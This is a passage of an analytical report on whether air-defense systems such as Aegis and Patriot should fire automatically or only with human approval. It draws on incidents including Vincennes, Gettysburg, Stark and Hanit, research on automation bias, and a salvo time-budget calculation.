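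*Vincennes* was almost certainly using manual or semi-automatic control for its long-range missiles, judging by the steps before the launch. The missile system supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order to take the target, then pressed a button marked "firing authorize", and the captain turned a firing key. The published investigation does not name the Aegis mode, and its section on the ship's combat doctrine is blank. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was broken, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

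The task force commander had also approved the shot. When the aircraft was 28 miles away, *Vincennes* reported it to him as an approaching F-14 and asked him to concur. He agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check the report, and his approval added no information to the captain's. Similarly, the Patriot posts in 2003 strengthened one another's belief in a missile that did not exist.

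Captain William Rogers knew about the aircraft for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent much of that time concentrating on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate threat. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had sent books and loose equipment flying. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the decision. Rogers also had reason to hurry, because Iran had air-launched missiles with a range of up to 13 miles.

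Senior officers disagreed about whether accurate reports would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data, and Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude had been decisive. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings, and it would have stayed "assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label. Fogarty and Crist have the better argument on altitude, because Rogers was evidently willing to wait when some of the evidence did not fit an attack. He had already held fire at 20 miles, against his adviser's request, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft.

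Aegis might also have shot down the airliner in automatic mode. It had better data than the crew was using, but an operator had labeled the track "assumed enemy". If the preset rules had allowed fire at such tracks, the system could have fired on the airliner. Crowe also noted that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking.

### USS Gettysburg

The crew of *Gettysburg* made nearly the opposite mistake by trusting equipment that was not working. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, fighters from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* were returning over the Red Sea after American strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis had responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defense for the carrier's group.

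According to Air Force Times, observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s returning to the carrier appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles. The ship fired one missile at each jet within about a minute. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the first jet's two aviators watched the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, whose crew had considered ejecting, and both crews survived.

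Several sources of information had failed or weakened at once. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks, sometimes displaying stale replies and sometimes not matching replies with tracks. Link 16, the radio network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing, a helicopter landing had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage, and a radar aircraft overhead also had a fault.

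The sailors on duty did not know about the fault in the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. A missing IFF reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile even when the system works. It is no evidence at all when the ship cannot read replies, because neither a friendly jet nor a cruise missile will appear to answer. Anyone who approved a shot partly because the track had not answered was relying on a test that could not identify a friendly aircraft.

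The crew also lacked the background knowledge that might have made them suspicious. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. A shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return.

Investigators still put most of the blame on the captain and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. They also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The War Zone reports that they judged the decision wrong given all the information available to the captain. So a more skeptical captain, with a team that knew what to check, might have decided not to fire. The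 Navy relieved the captain in January 2025.

Accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor training as a group, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" (people did not speak up strongly enough), but does not mention IFF. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, though its own account includes the IFF malfunction. A Navy officer told reporters, including one from The War Zone, that the IFF problem affected other ships as well, and another said the service had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct faults in Aegis. The equipment clearly mattered, but better procedures should have alerted the crew to its condition.

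The public accounts do not specify which mode Aegis was in. Investigators treated the shot as the captain's decision, which suggests that the system did not fire by itself, but this is weaker evidence than the button and key on *Vincennes*.

The aftermath suggests that a veto can come too late. After the first launch, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. To protect the second jet, a supervisor would have had to understand the mistake and intervene within about a minute. The jet survived only because the missile narrowly missed it.

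### Mistakes between aircraft in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 are sometimes mentioned alongside *Gettysburg*. One is the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) still attributes that loss to Kuwaiti air defenses, despite the report of a Kuwaiti fighter. In the other, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December after what Central Command's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the full investigation is continuing and that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

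Neither incident is evidence about the automatic modes of air defenses unless an inquiry finds that such a mode was involved. If pilots fired in both incidents, these are further examples of people mistakenly deciding to fire.

### Why people approve bad shots

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias can cause errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, such as by approving a shot at an aircraft the system has mislabeled.

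Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students monitor gauges in a simplified flight simulator. Half also had a computer aid that told them when to act. The researchers told this group that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had no aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about 65 percent of the time.

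Students in a laboratory are a poor substitute for a missile crew. Crews have far more training, but they have less time and risk being killed if they wrongly reject a warning. The experiment is still useful because its participants had everything that advocates of human approval usually ask for. They were allowed to disagree with the aid, had been told it could be wrong, and had accurate information in front of them.

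Long periods of waiting also weaken an operator's attention. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Semi-automatic mode has an advantage here because it requires the operator to respond, whereas the supervisor of an automatic system may have nothing to do for days. But an operator who has to approve a shot after a long, quiet watch may also have lost track of the air traffic.

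Expectation under stress can cause errors with or without automation bias. The *Vincennes* crew expected an attack because of intelligence warnings about the holiday weekend, recent F-14 flights and the gunboats, and they overlooked correct data. In the *Gettysburg* case, investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, according to Air Force Times. Telling crews to distrust their computers might have helped on *Gettysburg* but would have been bad advice on *Vincennes*.

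A simple formula shows what an approval rule can and cannot change:

mistaken shots = friendly tracks × (false label rate × share of false labels approved + rate of errors that people introduce)

In the earlier example of 2,000 friendly and civil aircraft, the system falsely labeled two "hostile." In automatic mode, it would fire at both. If people approved 65 percent of the false labels, as the students did with bad instructions, the expected number of mistaken shots would fall from 2 to 1.3. If they approved only 10 percent, it would fall to 0.2.

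People also reject correct labels. In the same example, a crew that wrongly rejected 5 percent of the 38 correctly labeled missiles would let about two through. Whether preventing mistaken shootdowns is worth that risk depends on how many missiles come and what they would hit.

The last term in the formula covers *Vincennes*, where the crew, not the computer, misidentified the aircraft as an F-14. Requiring approval reduces mistakes that begin with the machine but does little about those that begin with the crew. It could add to the crew's mistakes if it makes stressed people do more of the identification by hand.

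### The Army's practice and the Navy's

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. The two systems have similar automatic functions, and Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference in use mainly to the organizations.

Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 accidents, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. If so, the Army's habits had led crews to approve shots almost automatically. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, training consisted largely of repetitive drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it.

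The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify each track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that IFF might be malfunctioning and told them to have as many air units as possible look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. A crew that followed this advice when its own IFF was broken would treat the equipment failure as evidence that the contact was hostile.

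Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army leaned toward trusting the machine and the Navy toward trusting people, and that both approaches can fail. The conclusion is sensible, but the comparison cannot show which practice is safer, because the services face different threats and traffic and the number of accidents is tiny. The 1991 manual is also not good evidence of how the Navy trained before 1988. Kahn and colleagues overstate what Aegis did when they say it identified Flight 655 as civilian. It recorded a civil transponder code and a climb, which people had to interpret.

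The *Gettysburg* case further complicates the contrast, because an Aegis crew relied too much on its equipment a month after Kahn and colleagues described the Navy as biased toward human judgment. A large team does not protect against automation bias if all its members see the same faulty picture.

### When approval is more than a formality

Bode and Watts make the strongest general case that human approval can be a formality. They argue that air defense operators are short of time, and that decades of automation have left them with a smaller and harder job, in which they must judge a result without seeing how the computer reached it. By accepting this, they say, states have made a minimal human role seem normal. In their view, real control requires operators to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the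 system's output.

Bode and Watts's argument fits the Tornado accident well, because the crew did not know that Patriot often mistook aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. It fits *Vincennes* less well, where the machine's data were right and the decisive errors arose as people talked to one another. Bode and Watts are right that a person's presence proves little, but an operator who questions the machine more can also be wrong more often.

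Approval does the most good when the person giving it has independent information. The frigate *Sides* was about 18 miles from *Vincennes* and tracked the same airliner with its own radar. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, heard the report that the aircraft was an F-14 but judged it to be no threat because it was not going to pass close to his ship, it was emitting no fighter radar signals, and F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. Two of his crew also recalled identifying it as a regular flight that often carried pilgrims and telling an officer, who did not remember hearing this.

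Cox writes that Carlson did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that *Vincennes*, with its better radar, had better information. A rule requiring a second ship to make its own identification before firing could have revealed the disagreement. The task force commander's approval showed that requiring only a second officer's agreement would not have done so. Carlson's job was easier, though, because the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not fighting gunboats.

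The approver also needs time to use the information, and the number of minutes before impact can overstate how much time is available. Rogers had more than three minutes, but he was fighting two battles at once. His air defense adviser was also talking to headquarters by radio, and an inexperienced officer had taken over another post that might have provided a check. Fogarty recommended relieving the adviser of the radio work. Freeing one person to focus only on checking the track may do more to prevent mistakes than adding another approver.

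Some checks take only seconds. Crowe wanted senior air defense officers to confirm important reports, such as a change from climbing to descending, especially when the reports arrived just before the captain had to decide. Fogarty wanted altitude shown on the large displays and an IFF unit that followed the selected track. An approval rule could build on these measures by requiring the approver to read the altitude and the state of the IFF equipment from a console before approving. That would have helped on *Vincennes*, and possibly on *Gettysburg* if someone had reported the fault.

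Finally, the person has to be free to refuse. Rogers formally was, but after an Iraqi jet hit the frigate *Stark* in 1987, commanders had told captains that they did not have to wait for an attack before firing and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action after the airliner's destruction, and Crowe wrote that Rogers had done what the nation expected. A captain who held fire and lost the ship could expect much harsher treatment. Captains therefore have a strong reason to approve doubtful shots, which an approval rule does not remove.

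Junior people need the same freedom. An officer on *Vincennes* noticed the aircraft climbing, jumped up and told the captain it was possibly a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement continued. The captain had heard the doubt with roughly three minutes left, but nobody had to resolve it before firing. A useful rule would require someone to answer such an objection if time allows.

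### The shots people did not take

Accident records make human approval look less effective than it is, because a refused shot causes no accident and usually isn't investigated. Suppose a system recommends 20 mistaken shots and crews refuse 18. Human approval would have prevented 90 percent of the mistaken shots, but investigators would study only the two accidents, find that a person had approved both, and might conclude that approval never works.

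American ships showed restraint in some documented cases. In the month before Flight 655 was shot down, ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial aircraft, according to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation. Many of these encounters took place while Iran was attacking shipping. On 2 July the cruiser *Halsey* warned away a potentially threatening F-14. Cox mentions two Iranian aircraft that turned away after *Halsey*'s warnings that day. The next day, Carlson had *Sides* aim its missile radar at Flight 655, saw no reaction and did not fire.

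These cases show people using judgment, but they don't quite show that requiring human approval would prevent mistaken shootdowns. A challenge is much less serious than a recommendation to shoot, and an automatic system might also have been set to wait. *Sides* is the closest example, since its captain rejected a more capable ship's report of an F-14. *Gettysburg* may be another, because its crew also targeted a third F/A-18 and did not fire. The published accounts don't explain why, so it could have been a deliberate refusal or a matter of timing.

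Navies could collect much better evidence. The tapes from *Vincennes* preserved many of the operators' button presses along with the radar data, which let Fogarty's team reconstruct the engagement. Navies could use the same kind of recording to count the recommendations that crews refused and to check afterward what each target was.

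## What is lost when automatic fire is held back?

Holding back automatic fire slows a defense. How much the delay matters depends mostly on how many missiles arrive together and how fast they fly. A crew that needs ten seconds to approve each shot can deal with a few subsonic missiles, but a group of supersonic ones would overwhelm it. Most recorded attacks on American ships in the Red Sea have been small enough for people to handle, while Iran's barrages in 2026 were much larger.

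### A time budget for one ship

Anti-ship missiles often fly just above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar. The distance at which they come into view is the radar horizon, which depends on the heights of the radar and the missile:

radar horizon in kilometers = 4.12 × (√radar height in meters + √missile height in meters)

For a radar 16 meters above the water and a missile at 5 meters, this gives 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 25.7 kilometers.

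Suppose that the ship's interceptors fly at 900 meters a second and must hit a missile at least 2 kilometers away. An interceptor needs about 2 seconds to cover those 2 kilometers. Suppose also that the system takes 10 seconds to form a track, and that one officer then approves shots one after another, at 10 seconds each. The time left for approvals is:

(25,700 m − 2,000 m) ÷ missile speed − 2 s − 10 s

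Missiles flying at 300 meters a second, slightly below the speed of sound, leave about 67 seconds, enough for six approvals. Missiles flying at 900 meters a second leave about 14 seconds, enough for one. If eight missiles arrive together, the defense fails to fire at two of them at the lower speed and seven at the higher.

Approving all eight at once takes 10 seconds, the same as approving one. At the lower speed, this leaves 57 seconds for launching, and at the higher speed it leaves 4. The table assumes that the ship can launch one interceptor a second.

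| Who decides to fire | Missiles answered at 300 m/s | Missiles answered at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| A person approves the whole group once | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| The system, in automatic mode | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

A single approval for the group therefore recovers all of the loss against the slower missiles and more than half of it against the faster ones. A ship that could launch two interceptors a second would engage all eight missiles even at the higher speed. A ship that could guide only two interceptors at a time would struggle in any mode, and automatic fire would help it less than the table suggests.

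If each interceptor hits 80 percent of the time and the ship fires once at every missile it can engage, 1.6 of the eight missiles get through on average even with automatic fire. If the crew must approve each shot, that rises to 3.2 at the lower speed and 7.2 at the higher. Waiting for approval also uses up the time for a second shot. At the lower speed, the sixth missile is 4.7 kilometers away when the crew fires at it, and the interceptor meets it at 3.5 kilometers, too close for another attempt. In automatic mode, the sixth interceptor would meet its target about 16 kilometers out, about 46 seconds before the missile could come within 2 kilometers.

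Outside warning gives the crew more time. If the crew can start approving shots when a radar aircraft detects the missiles, a minute before they cross the ship's horizon, it gains six more approvals. The total is then enough to cover all eight of the slower missiles and seven of the faster ones. A second officer sharing the work would also help. Early warning or a larger team can make up for much of what a restriction takes away, as long as the warning comes and the data link works.

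The result depends most on the figure of 10 seconds per approval. If each approval took 5 seconds, the crew could approve 13 shots against the slower missiles but still only two against the faster ones.

### Deciding in the Red Sea

American destroyer crews have had to decide about this quickly since the Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, deputy commander of U.S. forces in the Middle East, told CBS that a captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a ballistic missile approaching at about 3,000 miles an hour. In the same broadcast, printed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer *Mason* said that the crew could see such missiles one to two minutes out. Tracking and the interceptor's flight evidently take up most of that time.

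Smith said the decision was the captain's. That captain and three others in the area had shot down more than a dozen ballistic missiles by then, so a person can apparently make this decision in time when missiles come one or a few at a time. The broadcast did not cover what Aegis would have done if the captain had said nothing.

Navy ships in the Red Sea fired many weapons by recent naval standards, but they averaged less than one round a day. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the commander of the Navy's surface forces, said they had fired 220 missiles and 160 five-inch shells over 15 months. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* breaks the missiles down into 120 SM-2s, 80 SM-6s and 20 of two other types. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports 380 separate engagements, but 380 is also the sum of the missiles and shells, so the figure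 probably counts rounds fired.

Counts that include aircraft and jamming are higher. Janes, the defense publisher, reports 770 "kinetic and non-kinetic" engagements for the carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower* and its escorts during a nine-month deployment that ended in July 2024. That still averages only about three a day for the whole group.

Daily averages could hide the short bursts that overwhelm a crew, but the available records of individual days show few of them. For mid-July 2024, Military Times (2024) lists between one and five drones or missiles destroyed on a typical day, some of them over Yemen before they threatened anyone. The destroyer *Carney* faced a heavier attack that included 12 drones and two cruise missiles, but the Houthis spread it over 10 hours, according to Task & Purpose. If the 14 weapons had come at even intervals, the crew would have had about 43 minutes for each.

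In early 2024 a Houthi cruise missile got within a mile of the destroyer *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. American destroyers had hit earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to SOFX, which relays a CNN report. A subsonic missile a mile away is about five seconds from impact. If the crew first considered using the gun then, only automatic fire would have been quick enough. The public accounts do not give the gun's mode, and the crew may have set it to automatic well beforehand.

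Officers interviewed for *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) gave reasons to doubt that an approval always takes 10 seconds. One said that a missile from Yemen is easy to recognize by its origin and speed, but drones "just act like airplanes". A former destroyer captain described having to select each doubtful track, verify it and query it again, because a drone and a friendly jet on the same bearing can swap tracks in the system. He called this hard with two aircraft and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. Approvals therefore take longer as traffic grows, and a crew could run out of time sooner than it would at 10 seconds per approval.

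The former captain also worried about false radar returns, which look like objects rushing at the ship and then vanish. Crews delete them so often that they might one day delete the return from a real missile. Boredom would not cause an automatic system to make this mistake, but the system might fire at the false returns unless someone had tuned it well.

### The first day of the Iran war

The attacks on the Gulf states in 2026 were much closer to saturation. Iran fired at the United Arab Emirates on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The UAE defense ministry counted 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones in that first attack, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 137 missiles, 209 drones* (2026). The ministry said air defenses destroyed 132 of the ballistic missiles and the other five fell into the sea.

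Launches had fallen to around 10 ballistic missiles a day by the third day of the war, and Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, found no apparent reduction after that. At the end of March the daily figure ranged from eight to 20, and the total had reached 433 ballistic missiles, 1,977 drones and 19 cruise missiles, according to Barton (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*. Nearly a third of the ballistic missiles fired in that first month had come on the first day. Aletihad later reported totals of 498 ballistic missiles, 2,141 drones and 23 cruise missiles.

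This pattern is the best recent evidence for the worry that an attack opens with its largest salvo. A limit on automatic fire would have been far more dangerous on 28 February than in mid-March. But the United States and Israel chose when that war started, so American commanders could have lifted a restriction and warned the Gulf states before the first strike. A country attacked without warning would not have that option.

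The ministry did not publish how many missiles and drones arrived together, which matters most for the time budget, or how many batteries shared the work. Iran surely fired many of the 346 in groups. If they had been spread evenly over 24 hours, one would have arrived about every four minutes, and one crew could have approved each shot without hurrying. The Emirates had three kinds of launchers, including Patriot, so no single crew faced the whole attack.

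Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) counts almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shahed drones across the Gulf by 30 March, based on incomplete official reports.

Governments have released even less about which modes their crews used. The most direct claim comes from a March article in The Times of London. In Kyiv Post's account of the article, analysts suggested that Gulf crews often left their systems in automatic mode while they took cover, whereas Ukrainian operators stayed at their posts and controlled the firing manually. UNITED24 Media's account has "sometimes" instead of "often". The analysts are unnamed, and Ukrainian advisers, who supplied much of the article's criticism, had reason to present their own methods favorably. The claim is plausible but does not establish how many shots the systems fired automatically.

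If crews did take cover, automatic mode made them safer, a benefit that a time budget does not measure. Iran was attacking the defenses and hit radars worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Requiring approval for each shot would keep people at consoles near those targets, unless the army could move the consoles somewhere safer. But a crew that has left the console cannot stop a mistaken shot.

Ukraine's experience shows that crews can do without automatic mode against some difficult attacks. Colonel Ignat, a Ukrainian officer quoted in *How Russia is taking advantage of the Iran war to pummel Ukraine*, said Patriot crews switch out of it because it uses too many missiles. Another Ukrainian in the article said Ukraine had hit more than 150 ballistic targets with PAC-3 interceptors. Kyiv Post reports that operators often disable automatic targeting and wait until the last possible moment to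 fire at newer Russian missiles, which change course to disguise where they are going.

Kyiv Post also mentions a Ukrainian unit that shot down 12 cruise missiles in two minutes with NASAMS, a Norwegian-designed system. That is one every 10 seconds, the same pace as in the time budget. The article does not specify whether someone approved each shot, but a good crew could have done so at that pace.

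Ukraine is an imperfect test, however, because its crews have had years of practice and fire sparingly to save scarce interceptors. The shortage has also let many missiles through. Neither mode could have helped in one attack in the summer of 2026, when Ukraine stopped only one ballistic missile. President Volodymyr Zelensky explained that the country had no interceptors left for its Patriots, according to Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026).

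### USS Stark

The strongest evidence that holding fire can be deadly comes from two ships whose defenses were not set to fire. Each ship faced a small attack that its crew did not expect.

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the American frigate *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. An Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at it, killing 37 sailors, and *Stark* never fired a weapon. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp finished the formal investigation that June. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a copy of his report with the opinions blacked out but most of the findings of fact intact.

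The crew had plenty of time by the standards of missile defense. A radar aircraft had reported the Mirage about an hour earlier, and *Stark*'s own radar picked it up at 20:58. At 21:03, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, a sailor asked to warn it, and the officer running the combat information center told him to wait. The jet turned toward the ship at 21:05, but nobody in the room noticed. It fired its first missile at about 21:07 and the second at about 21:08, and both hit at about 21:09.

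*Stark*'s Phalanx gun was in stand-by throughout the attack. The sailor assigned to it had gone to the toilet at about 20:50 and had not returned. No one was doing the job of the officer who controlled the ship's weapons either, and when someone finally went to take that seat, the ship's second-in-command was sitting in it and had to get up. According to the investigation, neither the officer in charge nor the technician on duty switched the gun even to its manual air defense mode, in which the crew could have ordered it to fire.

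Captain Glenn Brindel gave reporters a different account three days after the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reports him saying that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile struck. The investigators questioned the people at the consoles, so their finding that the gun was in stand-by deserves more weight. But Brindel's explanation of the ship's usual practice is credible. He normally kept the gun out of automatic because it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, and the rules of the time treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly.

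His concern was reasonable. According to an article about the attack from the U.S. Naval Institute, a private association that publishes on naval affairs, Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day. They had also flown 330 attack missions against shipping in the previous nine months. A gun left permanently in automatic mode could have fired by mistake on any of many occasions before the attack in which it might have saved the ship.

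Automatic mode might not have saved *Stark* anyway. The Naval Institute article judges that the gun could have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship broadside. But *Stark* kept its course, and the missiles came in from 30 degrees left of the bow, close to the edge of the gun's blind zone. The article found no sign that the gun's radar detected them. The crew had not fired the gun for calibration since 22 March, and a badly connected wire had intermittently made it fail one of its tests. Automatic mode would still have given the ship a small chance, and stopping even one missile would probably have saved lives, because each brought about 300 pounds of burning propellant into the area where the crew slept.

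Three days earlier, another crew had shown that a ship could prepare without automatic fire. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer *Coontz*, the crew asked it to identify itself and turned the ship so that its weapons could bear. They also put a missile on the launcher and armed the launchers for chaff, metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The jet never turned toward *Coontz*, so nobody knows how well these preparations would have worked. But they reduced the time the crew would have needed to fire, while leaving the decision to the crew.

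*Stark*'s crew would have had about two minutes from the first launch to the first hit, which is more than enough time to approve two shots according to the time budget. But the crew had no weapon that was both working and manned, and they did not believe that an Iraqi jet might attack.

### INS Hanit

On 14 July 2006, during its war with Israel, the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah fired two C-802 cruise missiles from the shore. The Israeli corvette *Hanit* was about ten miles off the coast. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2006), the first missile apparently flew high to distract the ship's defenses and hit a merchant ship farther out. The second struck *Hanit* in the stern and killed four sailors.

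*Hanit* carried a Phalanx and 64 Barak missiles, short-range interceptors for this kind of attack. A naval panel under Brigadier General Nir Maor found that an officer had deactivated the Barak system an hour before the attack without telling the captain, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship* cites a Defense News report that the officer had put the ship's active defenses on standby. Either way, the Barak system could not fire. The published accounts do not state whether the crew would otherwise have run it in automatic or semi-automatic mode.

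Israeli accounts give two reasons for the decision. Greenberg's *Inquiry* reported the day after the attack that the Navy's first inquiry had found the system was off because Israeli aircraft were in the area. The Jerusalem Post's *Intel. flaw to blame in INS Hanit attack* reports that naval officers said they had deactivated it because they did not know Hezbollah had such missiles. The two reasons are compatible, since an armed system looks like a danger with no benefit when friendly jets are overhead and nobody expects a missile. Military Intelligence said it had passed on information about the missiles in 2003. On the morning of the attack, one naval official raised the possibility of such missiles on a "gut feeling", and senior officers aboard dismissed it.

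Israeli officials disagreed about whether an active system would have stopped the missile. The panel concluded that the ship should have been able to thwart the attack. Rear Admiral David Ben Bashat, the head of the navy, argued that nobody could have prevented the hit. He said two other ships had detected the missile but mistaken it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. Industry and defense sources quoted in DefenceTalk's *Committee* claimed that any of *Hanit*'s four layers of defense, if on and working, could have defeated the missile. Some of those sources had an interest in the Barak's reputation.

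Ben Bashat's argument is weaker than it looks, because the other ships' mistake suggests only that a person on *Hanit* might also have refused to approve a shot. In automatic mode, a low, fast object heading straight for the ship might have met Barak's criteria whatever the crew believed. But Barak might also have fired at the returning jets, which is why the crew had wanted it off. The geometry is also in some doubt. *Hanit Analysis*, from the naval wargame publisher Admiralty Trilogy, concludes that the missile came from directly astern, so any weapon or radar with a blind zone there would have been useless.

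Neither ship faced a saturation attack. One missile hit *Hanit* and two hit *Stark*, and an alert crew with its weapons armed could have approved that many shots by hand. The attacks are therefore weak evidence that ships need automatic mode to survive, but they help show what can happen under a restriction. Both crews held back their defenses partly to protect friendly aircraft, which is the usual reason for limiting automatic fire, and both ended up with defenses that could not fire at all. Anyone who orders ships out of automatic mode has to make sure that crews keep the weapons armed, calibrated and manned, and that the captain knows the weapons' status.

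After the attack, the Israeli navy removed from his post the officer who had deactivated Barak and barred him from serving on its ships, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*. The captain received a reprimand. Other officers could easily conclude that leaving a defense off was riskier for their careers than leaving it on.

### New rules after Stark

The United States responded to the attack on *Stark* by encouraging captains to fire sooner. According to Crowe's review of the *Vincennes* investigation, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, it told captains they did not have to wait to be shot at, and it revised the rules of engagement to clarify their authority to act once another party showed hostile intent. In September 1987 it also reissued a notice warning aircraft in the Gulf that its ships were taking additional precautions.

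The older rules were less restrictive than this suggests. The rules in force when the Mirage attacked, which Sharp's investigation quotes, already gave a captain the right and the responsibility to protect the ship against an imminent attack. They included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." According to the Naval Institute article, Sharp concluded that the rules were sufficient for *Stark* to defend itself without taking the first hit.

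So the revision seems to have changed what commanders expected more than what they permitted. The Naval Institute article argues that *Stark*'s crew had different expectations. American forces in the Gulf worried most about mines and political embarrassment, and shooting down a friendly Iraqi jet would have been seriously embarrassing. A captain who arrived in 1988, however, knew that 37 sailors had died because a crew gave an approaching aircraft the benefit of the doubt.

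*Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 less than 14 months after the attack on *Stark*. The timing and Crowe's account give some support to the idea that the attack on *Stark* led to the shootdown. But the crew had other reasons to expect an attack, such as the Iranian ships and aircraft that had gone after American forces that April. The captain might have fired under the old rules too.

The sequence does show how hard it is to correct one kind of mistake without encouraging the other. Neither the attack on *Stark* nor the destruction of the airliner depended on automatic fire. In both cases, commanders had influenced how ready the crew was to shoot, and a change in that readiness can affect every ship in a region at once. Restrictions on automatic fire could swing the same way, tightening after a mistaken shootdown and loosening after a ship is lost.

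### The case for more automation

Many officers expect attacks to involve more drones and missiles than people can handle. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who leads the U.S. Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, made this argument at a symposium in Alabama in August 2025. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* reports that he expected swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm current defenses. He said "we will push the boundaries" on systems that can tell threats apart, positively identify them and automatically select the right weapon, "because we have to."

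Defense One describes this as destroying targets without having to involve a human. Gainey's quoted claim is somewhat weaker, since a system that selects the interceptor could still wait for a person to approve the shot. He also made accurate identification a condition and, according to the article, considered more sensors, intelligence and people more important than relying on automation alone. His position is therefore compatible with some restrictions in a crisis, though probably not with one that removes automatic fire altogether.

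The trend he pointed to is real. Kyiv Post reports that, according to Zelensky, Russia was launching 350 to 500 drones a day at Ukraine by March 2026 and aimed to reach 1,000. More computing power can also shorten the 10 seconds allotted to forming a track in the time budget. Better automation in these earlier steps would leave people more time to decide, which can make human approval easier to keep.

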